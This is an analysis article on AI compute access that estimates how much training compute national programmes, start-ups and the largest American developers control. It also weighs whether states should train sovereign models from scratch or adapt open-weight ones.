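| Programme | Chips | Status | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, one team in the national contest | About 1,000 | In use | About 7 × 10^24 |
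| India, Sarvam AI's allocation | 4,096 H100s | Granted in 2025 for six months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| UK, Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200s | In use, shared | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Switzerland, Alps | 10,752 GH200s | In use, shared | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| South Korea, frontier project | 10,000 Vera Rubins | Starts in 2027 | At least 7.8 × 10^25 |
| EU, one gigafactory | 100,000 or more | Planned for 2028 | At least 7.8 × 10^26 |

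Switzerland has done the most with the chips it already has. Training its Apertus language model took at most 4,096 of the chips in the Alps supercomputer, well under half of the total. At the 21% utilisation that the Apertus team considers realistic, all of Alps would do 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a little less than a GPT-4-scale training run requires.

Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, is about half the size of Alps. A GPT-4-scale run would take it nearly four months at 40% utilisation, with no other projects running. India had made about 38,000 GPUs available at subsidised prices by late 2025, but they belong to different providers and the government allocates them in separate allotments. One of the largest, 4,096 H100s for six months, went to the start-up Sarvam AI. In theory, that is enough for slightly more than a GPT-4-scale run, but it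 would leave no time for experiments.

South Korea is the clearest case of a state that tried one number of chips and decided it was too small. In 2025 the government began a contest to build a national model, with eliminations at each stage. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, reports that the teams are getting about 1,000 GPUs for the second half of 2026, which would cost 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team to rent. The rental cost indicates that each team gets its own 1,000 GPUs. That works out to just under $7 per GPU per hour, close to what a B200 cost in September, while 1,000 GPUs shared by all three teams would work out to about $20.

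Chips are only part of what decides the contest. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif Technologies, a small start-up, had the highest benchmark score in the second stage. Its model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif was still eliminated because experts and users rated its model as less useful, and it objected to the decision. Some people suspected Motif of tuning its model to the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

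The government's new frontier project is about ten times larger. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes an equity investment of 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, and 800 billion for training data. Participating companies must match the investment with private money. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per GPU, nearly three times a GB200's share of the cost of a complete cluster, so it probably also covers buildings, power or some years of operation.

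At a GB200's speed, 10,000 chips could do about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the final training run used 12–23% of that, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, it would get 4–7 × 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham estimates 2.4 × 10^25 for Kimi K3. So the project could plausibly match this year's best Chinese open-weight models in compute, and its stated aim is to compete with them. Its Rubin chips are faster than GB200s, which gives it some margin if competing models use more compute by the time its own is finished. A frontier-scale run in 90 days would need each Rubin to be more than six times as fast as a GB200.

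The European Union's plan is larger, but its funding is less certain. The EU is offering €10 billion to companies that build seven "gigafactories" (Associated Press, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). Each is to have at least 100,000 advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026), and the European Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. But Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) puts the money committed at about €1 billion.

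Even the full €30 billion (about $34 billion) looks too small, because it comes to only $4.9 billion per site. At $100,000 for a GB200 and its share of the building, the 100,000 chips promised for each site would cost $10 billion, about twice that. Either private investors will have to put in much more than the Commission expects, or the sites will be smaller or use cheaper chips.

A complete gigafactory would pass the first two questions. With 100,000 GB200s, it could finish a frontier-scale run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months if its operators gave one developer the whole site. But the frontier will have moved by the time it opens. The sites are supposed to be running by mid-2028, according to *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Stan, 2026). If the largest runs grow only 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4's estimated total, they will reach about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by then, ten times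 what 100,000 GB200s can do in 90 days. Newer chips would close some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

### Well-funded start-ups

Mistral, France's leading AI company, said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could do 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of GPT-4's total. In June 2025, Mistral also announced a site near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. At a GB200's speed, they could do 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly seven times GPT-4's total but little more than a quarter of what a frontier-scale run needs.

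The American start-up Reflection AI may have about 18,000 chips. It rents them from SpaceX for $150 million a month, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The estimate assumes it pays the same price per chip as Google, which rents 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. So a start-up that can raise billions of dollars can now train a model well past GPT-4's scale. A frontier-scale run on 18,000 GB200s would take about ten and a half months and leave Reflection no chips for anything else during that time.

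### Cursor's move from adapting to training

Cursor, the code-editor company, has moved from adapting someone else's model to training one from scratch. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) says the company built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor continued pre-training on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning in a simulation of its own product. Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

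Cursor nevertheless wanted a larger model. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX in April, Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute". A month later it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, using ten times as much compute in total. They released the model in July as Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes a new pre-trained mixture of experts, further trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. The data includes records of how developers and AI agents work on software, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

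The claim about 100,000 GPUs is less certain. It comes from 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026), a Chinese report on a June speech by Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell. He reportedly said the coming model had 1.5 trillion parameters and had been trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. But SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the number as "tens of thousands" of GB300s. Both could be true if Truell was counting in H100-equivalents, since 40,000 GB300s are equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Cursor had used those units in May to describe SpaceX's Colossus 2. The lower count is safer to use. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, between 20,000 and 90,000 GB300s could do 1.6–7 × 10^26 FLOP, so Grok 4.5 may or may not be a frontier-scale run.

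Grok 4.5 is close to the leaders, though how close depends on the test. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, it scored 62% with SpaceXAI's own set-up, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.8. When the company DataCurve ran a newer version with the same set-up for every model, Grok 4.5 scored 53%, GPT-5.5 67% and Opus 4.8 59%.

Cursor had good data, experienced staff and paying customers, but it could not get the chips alone. It got them by becoming part of a frontier developer. SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), and Cursor (2026) announced in August that the purchase was complete. Cursor is therefore weak evidence that a start-up can make this move.

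### The five largest American developers

Only a few companies pass the whole test easily. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that the five largest American developers could use for research, training and running models. The table gives these estimates in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column shows the share of each developer's 2025 fleet that a 90-day frontier-scale run would occupy.

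| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Share for a frontier-scale run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 14% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 26% |

A year earlier, the same run would have taken about two fifths of the chips at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and about four fifths at Anthropic or xAI. Now any of the five could do the run and keep most of its chips for other work.

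The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate that number. But Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, already had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere, so a total of more than a million is believable.

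To estimate Google DeepMind's computing power, Epoch AI started with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumed that 69% were installed and running, and assigned 46% of those to the laboratory. Google has said only that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and part of that half runs DeepMind's own models for business customers. The 46% is largely an informed guess, which is why the interval is so wide. Meta's estimate has the same weakness, because many of its chips are used to choose the posts and ads that people see on Instagram and Facebook.

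Companies also don't always use all their chips in one training run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 chips.

### Owning, renting and hosting

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the three developers with access to the most chips, but a ranking by ownership would leave them out because cloud companies own nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

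Renting works for OpenAI and Anthropic because they sign very large, long-term contracts, but the supplier can be a competitor. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so the chips that trained earlier Grok models are now used for Claude. SpaceX's fleet had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, but only about 0.8 million would be left for SpaceXAI after the rentals to Anthropic, Google and Reflection. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as interested in owning more of their computing.

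Estimates of what a state can train more often go wrong by counting every chip inside its borders, including those that foreign companies control. The United Arab Emirates is the best example. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Two hundred megawatts can power about 100,000 GB200s, enough for a frontier-scale run in two months, but the tenants will decide how to use them. The same hardware could repeat the pre-training of Abu Dhabi's own largest model, the largest K2-Horizon, in about six hours. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain has a similar arrangement with xAI for a planned 500-megawatt site.

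A host country gets benefits such as taxes, jobs and perhaps some bargaining power. But to train its own models, it needs a contract that reserves a large block of chips for months at a time.

### Who else could redirect enough chips

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the top five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the median estimates for the five developers in the table add up to 38% of that. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share would be about half, although the longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta.

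A frontier-scale training run would occupy about 1% of the 16 million chips for 90 days, so in principle the world could do nearly a hundred at once. In practice, only buyers that could free up that 1% could build a frontier model.

Google and Meta could move chips from advertising and cloud rental to their laboratories, but they are already frontier developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are more interesting candidates. If these five companies own 71% of 20 million chips, and Google and Meta own about 7.3 million of those, the other three own roughly 7 million. A frontier-scale training run would need about 2% of those 7 million. Epoch AI does not know how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon already use for their own models, but thinks it could be a lot.

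These companies have promised many of their chips to customers, though, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The problem is worse for smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave got about 45% of its revenue in early 2026 from one customer and 20% from another, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. It owns plenty of chips but could not use them to train its own model without breaking its contracts.

Outside China, perhaps three more companies could join the five with hardware they already have. Everyone else would have to buy or rent new chips, and that could get harder. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, grow a third faster than the total, and have about 80% within five years. The two companies would have to find the money, so this can't be taken as a forecast, but even half that shift would leave much less for states and start-ups.

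### Should a state train its own model or adapt one?

South Korea's government plans to run its sovereign model contest and a frontier project side by side. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt this plan. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University would concentrate resources on the frontier project because he expects companies and public bodies to use the better model once it exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state its goals first, consider upgrading existing models, and avoid paying twice for the same data. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that the two projects serve different needs. One is meant to spread AI through industry and government, and the other to address cybersecurity threats and problems that earlier models could not solve.

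The case for adapting an existing model is mostly about cost and quality. A Korean team's 1,000 GPUs supply about 4.4 million GPU-hours in six months. Thomson Reuters used 88,000 GPU-hours to adapt Qwen3.5-397B, so the same chip time would cover fifty final runs of that kind, for users such as courts, hospitals and schools. Each run would start from a model trained with far more compute than the state could afford. A national model trained from scratch also has to catch up with leading models that keep improving. South Korea first aimed for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, and officials now admit that the field has changed dramatically since then.

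Supporters of national training have several replies, of which the weakest is independence in general. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, calls computing power on the scale of the gigafactories "a strategic necessity", and European leaders worry that foreign countries could use Europe's dependence against it. But as Stan points out, the gigafactories will still use American chips, so a government that trains its own model on Nvidia hardware has replaced one foreign supplier with another. A downloaded open-weight model running on domestic servers offers much the same protection against a sudden cut-off, because it keeps working whatever its developer does.

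A stronger reason to train a model from scratch is control over what goes into it. Ciarfaglia and colleagues could choose their Italian text and document the whole process for European regulators. A state that adapts a downloaded model has to trust data it has usually never seen, and it can use retraining to fix only the problems it knows about. This hardly matters for a tourist-information service, but it might be reason enough for a defence ministry to train its own model instead of adapting a Chinese one.

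A buyer also needs skill. A team that has only fine-tuned models has never had to keep thousands of chips running for months, and it can't learn to do that quickly if open-weight releases stop. The South Korean contest seems to have helped teams build this skill, and even Lee Seong-yeob agrees that it advanced the country's technology. It is less clear how much of the skill carries over from 1,000 chips to 10,000, where failures come ten times as often and the network is much harder to run.

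Adapting an existing model is the better choice for almost every public service in a state with a few hundred or a few thousand chips. Training a smaller model from scratch every year or two still makes sense as practice and insurance, though governments should not present the result to voters as a rival to GPT-6. Apertus and EngGPT2 show that a mid-sized country can get enough chips to train such a model.

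South Korea's frontier project is harder to judge because 10,000 Rubins could produce a model on the scale of Kimi K3. By then, Moonshot or DeepSeek will probably have released a better one for free. If so, South Korea will have spent 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a model it can trust and people who know how to build the next one, but it could have downloaded a more capable model. Whether that is worth the money depends mainly on how likely the government thinks it is that Chinese developers will stop releasing their weights, or that South Korea will one day be unwilling to use them.
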